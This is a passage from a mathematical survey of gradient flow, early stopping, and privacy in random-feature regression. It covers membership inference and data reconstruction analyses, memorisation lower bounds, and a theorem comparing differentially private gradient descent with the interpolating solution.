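(vᵀβ)² e^(−4λt/n) + (σ²/λ)(1 − e^(−2λt/n))².

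The bias shrinks with time and the variance grows towards σ²/λ. Eventually, the bias falls more slowly than the variance rises, so if the labels are noisy, some finite stopping time always gives more accurate coefficients than the limit. This need not hold for predictions on new data, because errors in different coefficients can partly cancel.

In the example with features (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0), suppose the true coefficients are (1, 0, 0) but someone recorded the second label as 0 instead of 1. The limit is (1, −10, 0). At t = 10, the flow has reached about (0.52, −0.46, 0). The stopped model is less accurate on the first coefficient but far more accurate on the second.

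Early stopping closely resembles ridge regression, which shrinks the same directions by a different formula. A ridge penalty μ‖θ‖², added to the training loss (1/n)‖Φθ − Y‖², gives the fraction λ/(λ + nμ). Ali and colleagues match a penalty of 1/t to their flow, which runs at half the speed of the flow here, so the equivalent penalty is μ = 1/(2t). With x = 2λt/n, the two fractions are

1 − e⁻ˣ for gradient flow and x/(1 + x) for ridge regression.

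At x = 1 the fractions are 63% for gradient flow and 50% for ridge regression, and at x = 10 they are over 99.99% and 91%. Gradient flow leaves less bias at every x > 0, since e⁻ˣ < 1/(1 + x). Its fraction is at most 1.2985 times that of ridge regression, so its variance is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as large. The total coefficient error of gradient flow is therefore never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression.

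The proof makes no assumptions about the features or β and also covers the error on the training inputs. For new inputs, Ali and colleagues prove the bound only on average over true coefficients with no preferred direction, and they do not know whether it holds for every fixed β. With each method at its best setting, the average error of gradient flow is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge regression. In simulations with 500 samples and 1,000 Gaussian features, the ratio of the two lowest coefficient errors was 1.0036, much closer to 1 than the theory guarantees.

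*Optimal Confidence Band for Kernel Gradient Flow Estimator* (Cheng, Chen and Lin, 2026) gives a guarantee for kernel gradient flow with fixed input dimension. Kernel gradient flow corresponds to random features with unlimited p. When training stops at the best time, the estimator's largest error over all inputs shrinks at nearly the fastest rate that any method can guarantee. The result assumes a sufficiently smooth target and kernel eigenvalues that decay as a power of their rank.

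### How the error changes during training

In *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, Bodin and Macris (2021) derived formulas for the test error of random features at every training time. They again let n, p and d grow in proportion, with a linear target and noisy labels. The derivation is not fully rigorous because it assumes that certain random quantities settle to fixed values, but simulations matched the formulas.

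Their formulas show that the peak in test error at p = n takes time to develop. They measure time so that a direction with eigenvalue λ converges at rate λ/p. With n = 3d, the test error near p = n reaches a minimum between times 1 and 10, before the peak appears. By time 10¹⁰ the peak is fully visible. Stopping early avoids the peak because the flow fits the directions with tiny eigenvalues last.

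When p is much larger than n, the test error falls in two steps separated by a long plateau. The training error levels off after the first step, so it doesn't show that the test error will fall again. At p = 2n with noisier labels, the test error can fall, rise into a long bump and fall again. Experimenters had already seen such a bump when training deep networks, where it is called epoch-wise double descent.

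These curves differ from those of the flow started at zero. Bodin and Macris start the output weights at random values, which adds error in the unseen directions, and their plots include a small ridge penalty.

### Label noise and the 2026 phase diagram

Early stopping is a standard remedy for noisy labels, but it may not always help because of the self-induced penalty. If the limit already shrinks the linear part of the predictor enough, stopping earlier shrinks it too much. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) found exactly when early stopping helps for kernel gradient flow with n and d growing in proportion.

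In their problem, a fraction 1 − ε of the training labels is the sign of a linear function of the input, and the rest are random signs. They train with the squared loss and measure how often the model's sign disagrees with the true rule on new inputs. Early stopping lowers this error exactly when

b < b_c, where b_c = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1,

and b is the self-induced penalty defined above. If b is at least b_c, the test error keeps falling until the model has fitted every label, including the random ones. The boundary does not depend on the ratio n/d or on the scale of the starting weights.

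The threshold b_c is again a ratio of noise to signal. The best linear predictor explains a share (1 − ε)² · 2/π of the label variance, and the rest acts as noise, so b_c is the unexplained share divided by the explained share. Early stopping therefore helps exactly when an explicit ridge penalty would.

The threshold b_c is 0.94 with 10% random labels and 5.3 with half the labels random. It stays above 0.57 even as ε approaches 0, because a linear function cannot reproduce a sign exactly. Very wide ReLU random features have b ≈ 0.36, which is below the threshold for every ε, so they always benefit from early stopping in this problem.

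The benefit of stopping early can be small, however. With n = 1.5d and 10% random labels, the formulas give an error rate of 25.1% for the interpolating ReLU model, and no kernel in the family does better than 24.6% at any training time. For a kernel with b ≈ 1.89, early stopping helps only when more than 26% of the labels are random, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plot contours of its benefit from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

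A kernel with b equal to b_c achieves the lowest error in the family, but only after it has fitted all the labels. For kernels with a smaller b, ridge regression with the right penalty achieves the same error, while early stopping always gives a slightly higher error. This is because ridge regression can raise the effective penalty to b_c in every direction, whereas a single stopping time shrinks different directions by the wrong relative amounts.

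Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also ran experiments on real images from CIFAR10. The training set had 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, plus 1,400 cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". They tested the models on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs. With fixed features or small, shallow networks, the test error eventually rose as the model fitted the cars. The larger and deeper convolutional and residual networks reached their lowest test error after they had classified every car as labelled, and the error hardly rose afterwards.

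The deep networks behave like the kernel at the boundary, but the kernel theory does not explain how training would bring them to that boundary. Earlier analyses of shallow networks that learn their features found that fitting noisy labels eventually worsens predictions on new data. The finding that deep networks do no better when stopped early than when fully trained comes from image classification experiments.

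### When the limit is a weak reference

A small excess risk over θ* is weak evidence of good prediction when p is close to n, when the target has large nonlinear parts that n samples cannot determine, or when the signal is spread evenly over far more directions than there are samples. In the table, for example, a private linear model with p = 100n could match θ* by always predicting zero. Label noise alone is often a smaller problem, because at large p the gap between the limit and the best stopping time can be well under one percentage point.

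The limit can also predict new data poorly when the labels are noise-free and a linear rule fits them perfectly. Ranade and Sahai (2026) construct such a case in *The Fourth Quadrant*. One input direction, with variance γ, determines the label, and d other directions, each with variance 1, are irrelevant. In their simplified training set, every sample has the label 1 and the value √γ in the informative direction. The irrelevant parts of the samples are perpendicular to each other, and each has squared length d.

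By symmetry, gradient flow from zero moves along the sum of the training vectors. It stops when all the predictions equal 1, and the test error is then

(d² + nd) / (nγ + d)².

Always predicting zero has a test error of 1. With γ = 100, d = 50,000 and 15 samples, the interpolator's error is 0.94. If training had continued in the same direction past the labels, the error could have fallen to

d / (nγ² + d) = 0.25.

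That better predictor outputs about 26 on every training sample, although each label is 1. The interpolator needs 500 samples to reach the same accuracy.

The irrelevant directions cause this difference. On a training sample, most of the prediction comes from that sample's own irrelevant part, which the model was trained on. The model therefore reaches the label 1 while its coefficient on the informative direction is still far too small. Stopping earlier would make that coefficient even smaller. Ranade and Sahai prove that a single pass of SGD with a large step size comes within a logarithmic factor of the best predictor of this kind. So a noisy or unconventional training method could have a negative excess risk over θ* without being close to optimal.

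Diffusion models are a more extreme case. They generate images and other data by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it. Training adds Gaussian noise to the samples and fits a regression model to predict that noise. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues analyse this regression under kernel gradient flow from zero, with n proportional to d. This is the lazy, or kernel, regime of very wide networks.

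They find three phases of training. Over times of order d, the model learns the linear structure of the data and generalises. Later, the training loss goes to zero while the model loses what it had learned about the covariance of the data. On new inputs it then behaves as if the data were pure noise, with narrow peaks around the training samples that keep the training loss low. It approaches the exact minimiser of the training loss, which reproduces the training samples, only in the last phase. Overfitting is generally not benign here, and it comes well before memorisation.

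Early stopping is needed in this problem because the exact minimiser describes the training set rather than the distribution the data came from. Label noise cannot explain the need, since the noise left in the regression is exponentially small in d. Even a well-timed stop has limited value in the lazy regime, where the generated data always follow an approximately Gaussian distribution.

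## What the interpolating solution reveals about its training data

θ* can predict well and still be unsafe to publish. Anyone who has θ* and the random first layer can compute the model's output for any input. Since θ* fits every training label exactly, the output for a training input is its label. Suppose a hospital trains such a model to predict a test result from routine measurements and then publishes it. Someone who knows a patient's measurements, and knows that the patient was in the data, can compute that patient's test result.

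### Why no finite ε applies

The limit θ* is not differentially private, because it involves no randomness and changes when the data change. For neighbouring data sets D and D′ with different limits, let S contain only the limit for D. The definition then requires

1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ,

which no finite ε satisfies if δ is below 1. Such neighbours always exist. When the feature vectors are linearly independent, changing any one label changes θ*, because the same parameters cannot give two different predictions for one input.

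The randomness of the first layer doesn't make the solution differentially private. Users need the matrix V to run the model, so an observer sees both V and θ*, and for a given V the training data fully determine θ*. Gradient flow stopped at a fixed time and ridge regression also fail to be differentially private for this reason.

How far a single sample can move θ* is a more informative measure of how much a model leaks than whether it fails the definition. A method that publishes its data fails, but so does one whose output changes only in the tenth decimal place.

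### How far one sample moves the limit

Let θ₋ be the limit of gradient flow on n − 1 of the samples, and let the remaining sample have feature vector φ and label y. Let u be the component of φ perpendicular to the span of the other feature vectors. The prediction error of θ₋ on the remaining sample is e = y − φᵀθ₋.

Adding a multiple of u to θ₋ leaves the predictions on the other samples unchanged. Each unit of u changes the prediction on the remaining sample by φᵀu, which equals ‖u‖² because the rest of φ is perpendicular to u. Adding e/‖u‖² units therefore removes the error exactly. The resulting parameters fit all n labels and lie in the span of all n feature vectors. Only θ* does both, so

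θ* = θ₋ + (e/‖u‖²) u.

The sample moves the limit by a distance of |e|/‖u‖.

In the three-parameter example, the first sample alone gives the limit (1, 0, 0). The second sample has features (0, 1, 0) and label 1, so its error is 1 and its new part has length 1. Adding it moves the limit by 1, to (1, 1, 0). If its features are (0, 0.1, 0) instead, the error is still 1, but fitting the label now requires a weight of 10, so the limit moves by 10, to (1, 10, 0). With a feature of size 0.01, it would move by 100.

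The worst-case shift is therefore unbounded even when all labels are bounded and every feature vector is scaled to length 1. Suppose one sample has features (1, 0, 0) and label 1, and a second has a feature vector of length 1 at an angle of 0.01 radians to the first and label −1. Adding the second sample moves the limit by about 200. No fixed amount of noise added to the finished solution can hide shifts of every size.

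Typical shifts are much smaller. *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2023) proves that ‖u‖² is at least λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix K. Under the assumptions of their later work on private training, λ_min is at least of order p with high probability. An error of constant size then moves θ* by at most order 1/√p. Since θ* has length of order √(n/p), this shift is at most order 1/√n of its length. Differential privacy cannot rely on this, because its bound must hold for every pair of neighbouring data sets, including those with nearly identical samples.

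The 2023 paper also gives the effect on predictions. Adding the sample changes the prediction for an input x by

e · φ(x)ᵀu / ‖u‖².

For the sample itself, the fraction equals 1, so the prediction for it changes by exactly e. The square of this change, averaged over samples, is the test error of the model trained on n − 1 samples. A model that already predicts well therefore has little to memorise about a typical new sample, apart from the noise in its label.

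Bombari and Mondelli use this to study how models memorise irrelevant details. They split each input into an informative part, such as a picture of an animal, and an independent background of noise. After training, they give the model only the background. The background is unrelated to the label, so any correlation between the model's answer and the true label comes from memorising that sample. They bound the covariance between the answer and the label by the product of the fraction above, the square root of the test error and the standard deviation of the labels. For random features, they prove that the fraction is close to a positive constant. Better prediction therefore weakens this kind of memorisation, and their experiments on standard image data sets showed the same pattern for several kinds of neural network.

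### Inferring who was in the data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a record was in the training data. If the model interpolates noisy labels, this is trivial for an attacker who knows the record's label, because the model's error on the record is zero if it was in the data and almost never zero otherwise. *Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) therefore studies an attacker with less information.

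Their attacker knows n, the training method and the distribution of the data, and sees an input x₀ and the model's prediction for it, but not the label, the error or the parameters. x₀ is equally likely to be a random training input or a new one. The attacker's membership advantage is the share of training inputs it identifies as members minus the share of new inputs it mistakes for members. The advantage is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

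The inputs consist of D independent Gaussian measurements with variance 1. The labels are a random linear function of all D measurements plus noise of variance σ², but the model uses only the first p. Tan and colleagues let n, p and D grow together, with p larger than n. For a given x₀, the prediction then follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero in both cases. Its variance is

- σ₀² = (n/p) · [1/D + (1 + σ² − p/D)/(p − n − 1)] · ‖x₀,ₚ‖² for a new input, where x₀,ₚ contains the p measurements used;
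- σ₁² = σ² + ‖x₀‖²/D for a training input.

The second variance is simply that of the label, because the model outputs the label of every training input. It does not depend on p, whereas the first shrinks as p grows. Once σ₁ exceeds σ₀, large predictions are a sign of membership. The best attack answers "member" when the squared prediction exceeds

α² = σ₀²σ₁² ln(σ₁²/σ₀²) / (σ₁² − σ₀²),

and its advantage is the average over x₀ of

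2[N(α/σ₀) − N(α/σ₁)],

where N is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. If σ₁ is below σ₀, the two swap roles.

When D is much larger than p, the ratio σ₁²/σ₀² for a typical input is about p/n − 1, and the formula gives these values:

| p/n | Membership advantage | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 58% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 58% |
| 5 | 0.32 | 66% |
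| 11 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 101 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 1,001 | 0.93 | 96% |

Differential privacy with ε = 1 and a negligible δ limits every attacker, including one who knows the parameters and all the other records, to an advantage of 0.46. An attacker who sees a single prediction from the interpolating solution exceeds this limit at p ≈ 9n.

Some of this advantage comes from the model's poor predictions. With uncorrelated inputs and p far above n, θ* predicts almost zero for new inputs but reproduces the labels of training inputs, so training inputs are easy to tell from new ones. Wide random-feature models can predict new inputs much better. If their predictions for new inputs have variance 1 and the labels have variance 1.5, the same formula gives an advantage of only 0.10, however large p is.

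Tan and colleagues found that the advantage grew with p in a simulation with random ReLU features, but the simulation had only 100 samples and 5,000 input dimensions, so accurate prediction was hardly possible. The advantage also grew with p in a time-series regression. Their motivating example for that experiment is a hospital that fits a curve to a patient's blood glucose readings, and an attacker who wants to know whether the patient visited at a particular time.

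They also prove a formula for ridge regression, in which a stronger penalty gives the attack a higher advantage when p is much larger than n. The penalty shrinks predictions for training inputs, but it also shrinks those for new inputs, enough to make the two easier to distinguish. Stopping the flow early resembles ridge regression, so it may not protect against this attack either, although the theorem does not cover it.

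The membership advantage is an average, so it can hide large differences between people. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, calculate the risk for individual samples in ordinary least squares with Gaussian data and more samples than parameters. They compare a sample's expected loss when the model has trained on it with its loss when the model has not. To first order, the difference is

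2ε²h/(n − p),

where ε is here the sample's deviation from the true linear rule, and h measures how unusual its features are. People with unusual measurements and unexpected outcomes are the most exposed. The formula does not apply to θ*, which needs p larger than n, but the authors extend the idea to the last layer of deep networks. In their experiments, the resulting score identified the most vulnerable samples better than the training loss did.

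### Recovering the inputs

An attacker with a list of candidate records can also use an accurate membership test to recover the ones in the training set. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, analyse this for training sets drawn from a list of n²/q candidates, where q is a small failure probability. The test may wrongly flag a non-member with probability at most of order q²/n².

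The attack of Tan and colleagues is far too inaccurate to pick out the training set from a list of candidates. At p = 101n, it wrongly flags about 3% of new inputs. With n = 1,000 and q = 0.1, the list has 10 million candidates, so the attack would wrongly flag about 300,000 of them. But if the list includes the noisy labels, checking which candidates an interpolator fits with zero error identifies its training set exactly.

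Recovering the inputs without a list is harder, but the span argument suggests when it is possible. The limit θ* is a weighted sum of the n training feature vectors, each a known function of d unknown input numbers. The p entries of θ* therefore give p equations for roughly dn unknowns. If p is much larger than dn, a wrong set of inputs should not produce the same θ*.

Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2026), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, propose that the whole training set can be reconstructed when the number of parameters p is much larger than dn, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of values in each. Fitting the labels takes only about n parameters. For 100 colour images of 3,072 values each, n is 100 and dn is about 307,000.

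Their first theorem considers n candidate inputs, scaled to the same length √d as the training inputs. If the span of the candidates' feature vectors contains all the training feature vectors, then with high probability every candidate is close to some training input, at a distance much smaller than √d. The theorem assumes that

- n is at most of order d, and p is much larger than nd log²d;
- the training inputs are independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails;
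- the nonlinearity is smooth and satisfies some further technical conditions.

The result would be false for linear features. The vectors x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ span the same plane as x₁ and x₂, so the original inputs cannot be identified from the plane. Plain linear regression also cannot pass the threshold, because it has p = d.

The first theorem allows several candidates to be close to the same training input, so other inputs might have no candidate close to them. The second theorem rules this out, but only for n = 2. With more samples, the number of patterns of duplicates grows combinatorially, and Iurada and colleagues only conjecture that the result holds.

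Both theorems also assume that the attacker knows the whole span of the training feature vectors. A published model contains only one vector in that n-dimensional space, θ*. The theorems therefore do not prove that θ* determines the training inputs.

Iurada and colleagues tested this numerically by fitting random ReLU features to 50 images of frogs and 50 of trucks from the CIFAR-10 data set. They then searched for 100 inputs whose feature vectors could be combined to give θ*. The training error vanished once p reached n, but the reconstruction error fell sharply only when p reached about dn. At p = 10dn, about 3 million parameters, all 100 reconstructed images looked almost the same as the originals. With another random seed, some came out as photographic negatives. This happens because ReLU does not meet one of the technical conditions, and adding a hyperbolic tangent to it removed the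 ambiguity.

Adding a ridge penalty did not change the threshold in their experiments. This fits the theory, since the ridge solution also lies in the span of the training feature vectors. Gradient flow from zero stays in that span at every time t, so early stopping alone does not remove the structure that makes reconstruction possible.

In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for reconstructing training inputs from θ* itself. It applies when any two training inputs are at least Δ apart and every training sample has a weight of size at least c in θ*. If p is large enough, then with high probability an exact solution of the reconstruction problem contains an input within Δ of each training input.

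The required p grows with d(W/c)⁴, where W is the total size of the weights. Since W/c is at least n, p must be at least of order dn⁴, which is much larger than dn. If the inputs lie in a subspace of dimension r, then r replaces d in this requirement. The problem is also non-convex, and nobody has proved that a practical search finds its exact solution.

For networks that train all their layers, the evidence is mixed. Iurada and colleagues reconstructed CIFAR-10 images from two-layer and deep residual networks once the last layer had more than about dn parameters, assuming that the attacker also knew that layer's initial weights. However, *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that a related attack on two-layer ReLU classifiers has infinitely many wrong solutions. That attack uses the maximum-margin conditions, which training with the logistic loss approaches.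 When the training inputs do not span the whole input space, some of these solutions are arbitrarily far from the real data.

The two results do not contradict each other. In a classifier that satisfies the margin conditions, the first-layer weights are combinations of the training inputs, so moving a candidate input in a direction perpendicular to all of them changes nothing inside the network. Random first-layer weights have components in every direction, so the same move changes the random features. Refael and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows neither the number of samples nor the length of the inputs. In their experiments, attacks became less accurate as the attacker knew less about the range of the data.

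Iurada and colleagues suspect that the whole data set cannot be recovered when p lies between n and dn, because p numbers of fixed precision cannot store dn others. A single record may still be at risk. They cite work by Balle and colleagues showing that, in certain models, someone who knows all the other records can reconstruct the missing one. Differential privacy is designed to protect against an attacker who knows this much. The leave-one-out formula shows that the information about the missing record is in the difference between θ* and θ₋, which points along the new part of that record's feature vector.

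The reference that Bombari and Mondelli use for private training probably lies above the reconstruction threshold. They assume that p is at least of order n² and that n is much larger than d, so p is much larger than dn. Iurada and colleagues prove their theorems only for n at most of order d, which excludes this case, but they expect the results to extend to larger n. If they do, a private model with a small excess risk predicts about as well as a model that could expose its entire training set.

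### When accurate prediction requires memorisation

A private method cannot match θ* when accurate prediction depends on memorising individual samples, as it does in some problems. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) studies classification of data from many subgroups, most of them rare. He counts a label as memorised if the model predicts it correctly after training on that sample but probably would not have otherwise.

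A subgroup that appears only once in the training data may be an outlier that will never recur, or one of many rare subgroups that together make up a sizeable share of new data. A learning method cannot tell which from one sample, so its best strategy is to memorise every such sample. Feldman proves that each one it fails to fit adds a fixed amount to its expected error.

In his example, there are 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 samples, and the frequency of the i-th most common subgroup is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are the only one from their subgroup. A method that does not fit these samples has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible error, which is about 15% with ten classes. With ε of order 1, a differentially private method cannot memorise individual labels, so it has this extra error, mostly on rare subgroups.

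Linear regression can also require a close fit. Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, study uncorrelated inputs with more parameters (p) than samples (n) and a signal of variance 1. They find that, for small noise variance σ², the largest training error compatible with the best possible prediction is about σ⁴/(1 − n/p), far below σ². With p = 2n and σ² = 0.01, this limit is about 0.0002. Above it, the error on new data rises, eventually at least in proportion to the training error.

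Ridge regression with the right penalty is the best predictor in this problem, but it improves on θ* by only about 0.0004 in the same example. Its training error is small but not zero, so good prediction requires fitting most of the noise in the labels, though not all of it.

Both results are about labels. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) address inputs in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* They construct problems in which every sufficiently accurate model must contain nearly all the information about many of its training inputs, even information irrelevant to the task. This is of order nd bits, the same order as the number of parameters at the reconstruction threshold. However, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) point out in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* that this lower bound depends on classes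 with only one training example each.

Feldman and his co-authors study how much information a model must retain about its training examples as the number of examples grows. In one of their problems, a model has to distinguish points in a Gaussian cluster from background points. They count only the information the model holds about its examples beyond what those examples show about the cluster itself. With n examples in d dimensions, any accurate method must retain at least on the order of d/n bits, and simple methods come close to that minimum for n up to about √d. In 10,000 dimensions, going from one example to 100 therefore reduces the minimum by a factor of about 100.

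Levi and Dagan prove a broader result for a family of convex learning problems with far more dimensions than samples. If a method predicts accurately for every data distribution, then for at least one distribution an attacker can reconstruct a constant fraction of the training points. The attacker chooses that distribution to suit the method and knows the distribution's parameters. The theorem rules out methods that are both accurate and safe for all distributions, but it does not show that a particular real data set is at risk.

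The random-feature problem that Bombari and Mondelli study is much more favourable to privacy than Feldman's long-tailed example. It has far more samples than the linear plateau requires, and because the surplus improves prediction very little, a private method can use it to offset its noise. The rare subgroups in Feldman's example have no such surplus, and many of them have a single sample among the 50,000.

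## Private gradient descent on random features, measured against the gradient-flow limit

In a wide enough random-feature model, DP-GD predicts new data about as well as θ*. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the difference in expected loss tends to zero as the number of samples and the input dimension grow together, even if ε slowly shrinks. Their bound does not get worse as p increases, whereas earlier bounds became useless once p exceeded n. However, the theorem is asymptotic, and at the size of ordinary image data sets its bound is too weak to rule out a large gap. The evidence that the gap is small at such sizes comes from experiments.

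### Why gradient flow is the reference

The main reason is that θ* is what the same algorithm produces without clipping, noise or early stopping.

Theorists had already worked out the error of θ* on new data for random features, so a small gap between the private model and θ* also gives the private model's error. *Differentially Private Random Feature Model* (Liao, Needell and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same minimum-norm interpolator but adds noise to the finished solution to make it private.

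The features and training data alone determine θ*, so there is no stopping time to choose. Gradient flow stopped at the best time may predict better, but that time depends on the signal and the label noise, which nobody knows in advance.

### Why earlier bounds fail when p exceeds n

A 2014 bound by Jain and Thakurta is typical of the earlier work. Up to logarithms, it limits the excess risk to

L ‖θ‖ / (√n ε),

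where ‖θ‖ is the length of the solution and L is the Lipschitz constant, the greatest length that one sample's gradient can have. The number of parameters does not appear, so the bound looks as if it should work for over-parameterised models.

Bombari and Mondelli estimate L and ‖θ*‖ for random features. The feature vectors have norm of order √p, and θ* has norm of order √(n/p). The squared loss has no finite Lipschitz constant L, so they consider only parameters with norm at most ‖θ*‖. Predictions from these parameters can reach √p · √(n/p) = √n. A sample's gradient is proportional to its error times its feature vector, so it can reach √n · √p. Multiplying by ‖θ*‖ gives n, and the bound becomes √n/ε. With 10,000 samples and ε = 1, the bound is 100, whereas always predicting zero has a loss of at most 1 if the labels are between −1 and 1.

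The unbounded slope of the squared loss is only part of the problem. For a loss whose slope never exceeds 1, L falls to √p and the bound falls to 1/ε. At ε = 1, the bound is still as large as the loss of predicting zero, and more data does not reduce it.

Other bounds have the same weakness. Ma and colleagues (2022) replaced p with the trace of a matrix that measures the curvature of the loss, but for random features this trace is at least of order p. In *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) quote a bound of order √(d log(1/δ))/(nε) for general convex problems in d dimensions. Training a random-feature model is a p-dimensional problem, so this bound is also at least of order 1/ε when p is at least n².

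These bounds are correct, but they cover many more problems than random features. A Lipschitz constant describes how steep the loss is in its steepest direction. Random noise in thousands of dimensions hardly ever points that way, so a sharper bound has to account for the direction of the noise.

### DP-GD as gradient flow with Brownian noise

In the version of DP-GD that Bombari and Mondelli analyse, each step of size η adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation √η · s to every parameter, where

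s = 2Cσ/n.

The variances of independent noise terms add up, so T steps contribute a variance of ηT · s². For a fixed training time t = ηT, this does not depend on the number of steps. The step size can therefore shrink to zero, as in gradient flow, without the noise vanishing or exploding. In the limit the accumulated noise is a Brownian motion B(t), a continuous random path whose variance grows in proportion to time. Leaving clipping aside, the parameters Θ(t) follow the stochastic differential equation

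dΘ = −∇L(Θ) dt + s dB(t), with Θ(0) = 0.

The average of Θ(t) over the noise is exactly the gradient-flow path θ(t). This is because the noise averages to zero and the gradient of the squared loss is linear in the parameters, so the average gradient equals the gradient at the average parameters. This equality would not hold for a network that trains all its layers.

Individual private runs scatter around the gradient-flow path. Along an eigendirection of ΦᵀΦ with eigenvalue λ, Bombari and Mondelli find that the scatter has variance

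s² n (1 − e^(−4λt/n)) / (4λ) if λ > 0, and s²t if λ = 0.

The variance of the parameters levels off in directions that the training data determine, because the gradient keeps pulling the parameters back, but it grows without limit in unseen directions, where there is no such pull.

In the earlier example with features (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the gradient pulls the first parameter back at rate 9 and the second at rate 1, so their variances tend to s²/18 and s²/2. The third parameter, which gradient flow leaves at 0, has variance s²t at time t.

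Private training must stop for another reason as well. The privacy guarantee requires σ to grow with the square root of the planned training time, so s² is proportional to t. Write s² = at, where

a = 32 C² log(1/δ) / (n²ε²).

The variance of the third parameter at the end of training is then at², and even the first two variances grow in proportion to t. The table shows the result for a = 0.01, again without clipping.

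| Stopping time t | Squared gap left by stopping early | Noise variance of θ₁ | Noise variance of θ₂ | Noise variance of θ₃ | Expected squared distance from θ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.372 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.250 | 0.278 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.100 | 4.000 | 4.111 |

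The best stopping time is close to 2. After that, almost all the added error comes from θ₃, which the data contain no information about. The prediction for a new input with features (0, 0, 1) would be entirely noise.

The number of such directions, p − n, grows with the model. This is the usual argument that over-parameterisation must harm private training, and some developers train fewer parameters because of it.

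### Why extra features do not add noise to the predictions

The argument leaves out how the training time and the size of each parameter change with p, the number of features. If p doubles, feature vectors become √2 times as long, so gradients do too, and C has to grow by a factor of √2. But the eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ grow in proportion to p, so every direction converges twice as fast and training can stop in half the time.

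The random displacement of each parameter is proportional to the training time multiplied by C, so it shrinks by a factor of √2. A new prediction now adds up twice as many of these displacements, and because they are independent, the standard deviation of their sum grows by a factor of √2. The two effects cancel, so the noise in the prediction stays the same.

The noise in the parameters can still be large. Up to constants and logarithms, the noise vector has length d/(nε), whereas θ* has length √(n/p). With d = 3,000, n = 50,000, ε = 1 and p = n², the noise has length 0.06 and θ* has length about 0.0045, so the private parameter vector is about 13 times as far from θ* as θ* is from zero.

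The private solution's predictions can still be close to those of θ*. The noise is spread over p directions, so it adds an error with a standard deviation of only about 0.06 to the prediction for a typical new feature vector. θ* is much shorter than the noise vector, but it is a combination of training feature vectors and aligns with new ones well enough to give predictions of order 1. Bounds based on the distance between parameter vectors do not account for this difference.

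### The theorem

The result concerns random-feature regression with a Gaussian first layer, squared loss, a start at zero and a step size that tends to zero. Bombari and Mondelli assume the following:

- The n samples are independent draws from one distribution, and the labels are bounded.
- The inputs all have length √d, have no heavy tails, and vary in every direction. More precisely, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ stays above a positive constant.
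- The activation, which is the nonlinear function applied to Vx, has a bounded slope. On standard Gaussian inputs its average is zero and it has a linear component but no quadratic one. The hyperbolic tangent qualifies and ReLU does not.
- n is much larger than d log²d and much smaller than d^1.5/log³d.
- p is at least of order n², and log p is of the same order as log n, so p can be any fixed power of n from the square upwards.
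- δ is between 0 and 1, and ε is below 8 log(1/δ) but much larger than (d/n) log⁵n √log(1/δ).

The training time and clipping constant are

ηT = d log²n / p and C = √p log²n,

and σ takes the smallest value that the privacy guarantee allows.

The absolute difference in expected loss between the private solution and θ* is then at most of order

(d/(nε)) log⁵n √log(1/δ) + √(d/n) + √(n log³d / d^1.5),

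with a probability that tends to 1 as n grows. Without the logarithms, the bound is

d/(nε) + √(d/n) + √(n/d^1.5).

All three terms tend to zero if n is much larger than d but much smaller than d^1.5, and if ε is much larger than d/n. Since d/n tends to zero, ε can also shrink, so the result covers increasingly strong privacy.

Only the first term depends on ε. The other two come from stopping early, and the prescribed stopping time does not depend on ε. Compared with gradient flow stopped at the same time, the private model loses at most about d/(nε).

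The privacy guarantee does not depend on the assumptions about the data. If the data violate them, the model may predict poorly but is still (ε, δ)-differentially private.

### How the proof works

Earlier proofs usually bound the private solution's excess training loss with general tools for convex optimisation, then extend the bound to new data with a stability argument. Bombari and Mondelli instead track the whole random path of the parameters. They deal with clipping first because the exact solution of the stochastic equation is available only without clipping.

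Clipping each sample's gradient effectively changes the loss, and the resulting equation has no simple solution. The proof instead follows the solution of the unclipped equation and shows that, with high probability, no sample's gradient reaches the clipping threshold C before training stops, so the clipped and unclipped runs are identical.

A sample's gradient is twice its error times its feature vector, whose length is of order √p. The gradients therefore stay below C = √p log²n if every training error stays well below log²n throughout the run. The proof splits the error into a part from the average path, which is gradient flow, and a part from the noise, and bounds each by order log n.

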